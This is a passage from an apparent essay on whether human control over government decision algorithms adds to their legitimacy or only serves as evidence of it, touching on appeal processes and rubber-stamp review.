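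A more modest conclusion is that human control contributes to legitimacy, along with public authorisation, published reasons and the right to appeal. This fits the comparison of Northland and Southland, where a good appeal process made up for much of what was missing at the first decision. It also fits the aim Robbins described to Delta, which was to understand how people can keep control of algorithms in a way that helps to realise a liberal democratic society. But an agency might then treat the safeguards as interchangeable and offer better statistics in exchange for less review. For serious measures, agencies should not trade away the ability to change an individual result.

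The weakest conclusion is that human control is evidence of legitimacy. A government that lets officials overrule its program and makes them defend their decisions in court probably respects other limits too. On this view, control might not itself add legitimacy, but it could still help citizens judge a system they cannot inspect. However, a government can easily fake this evidence by hiring people to approve whatever the program recommends. Citizens would learn more from how often officials have overruled the program and what happened to their careers afterward.
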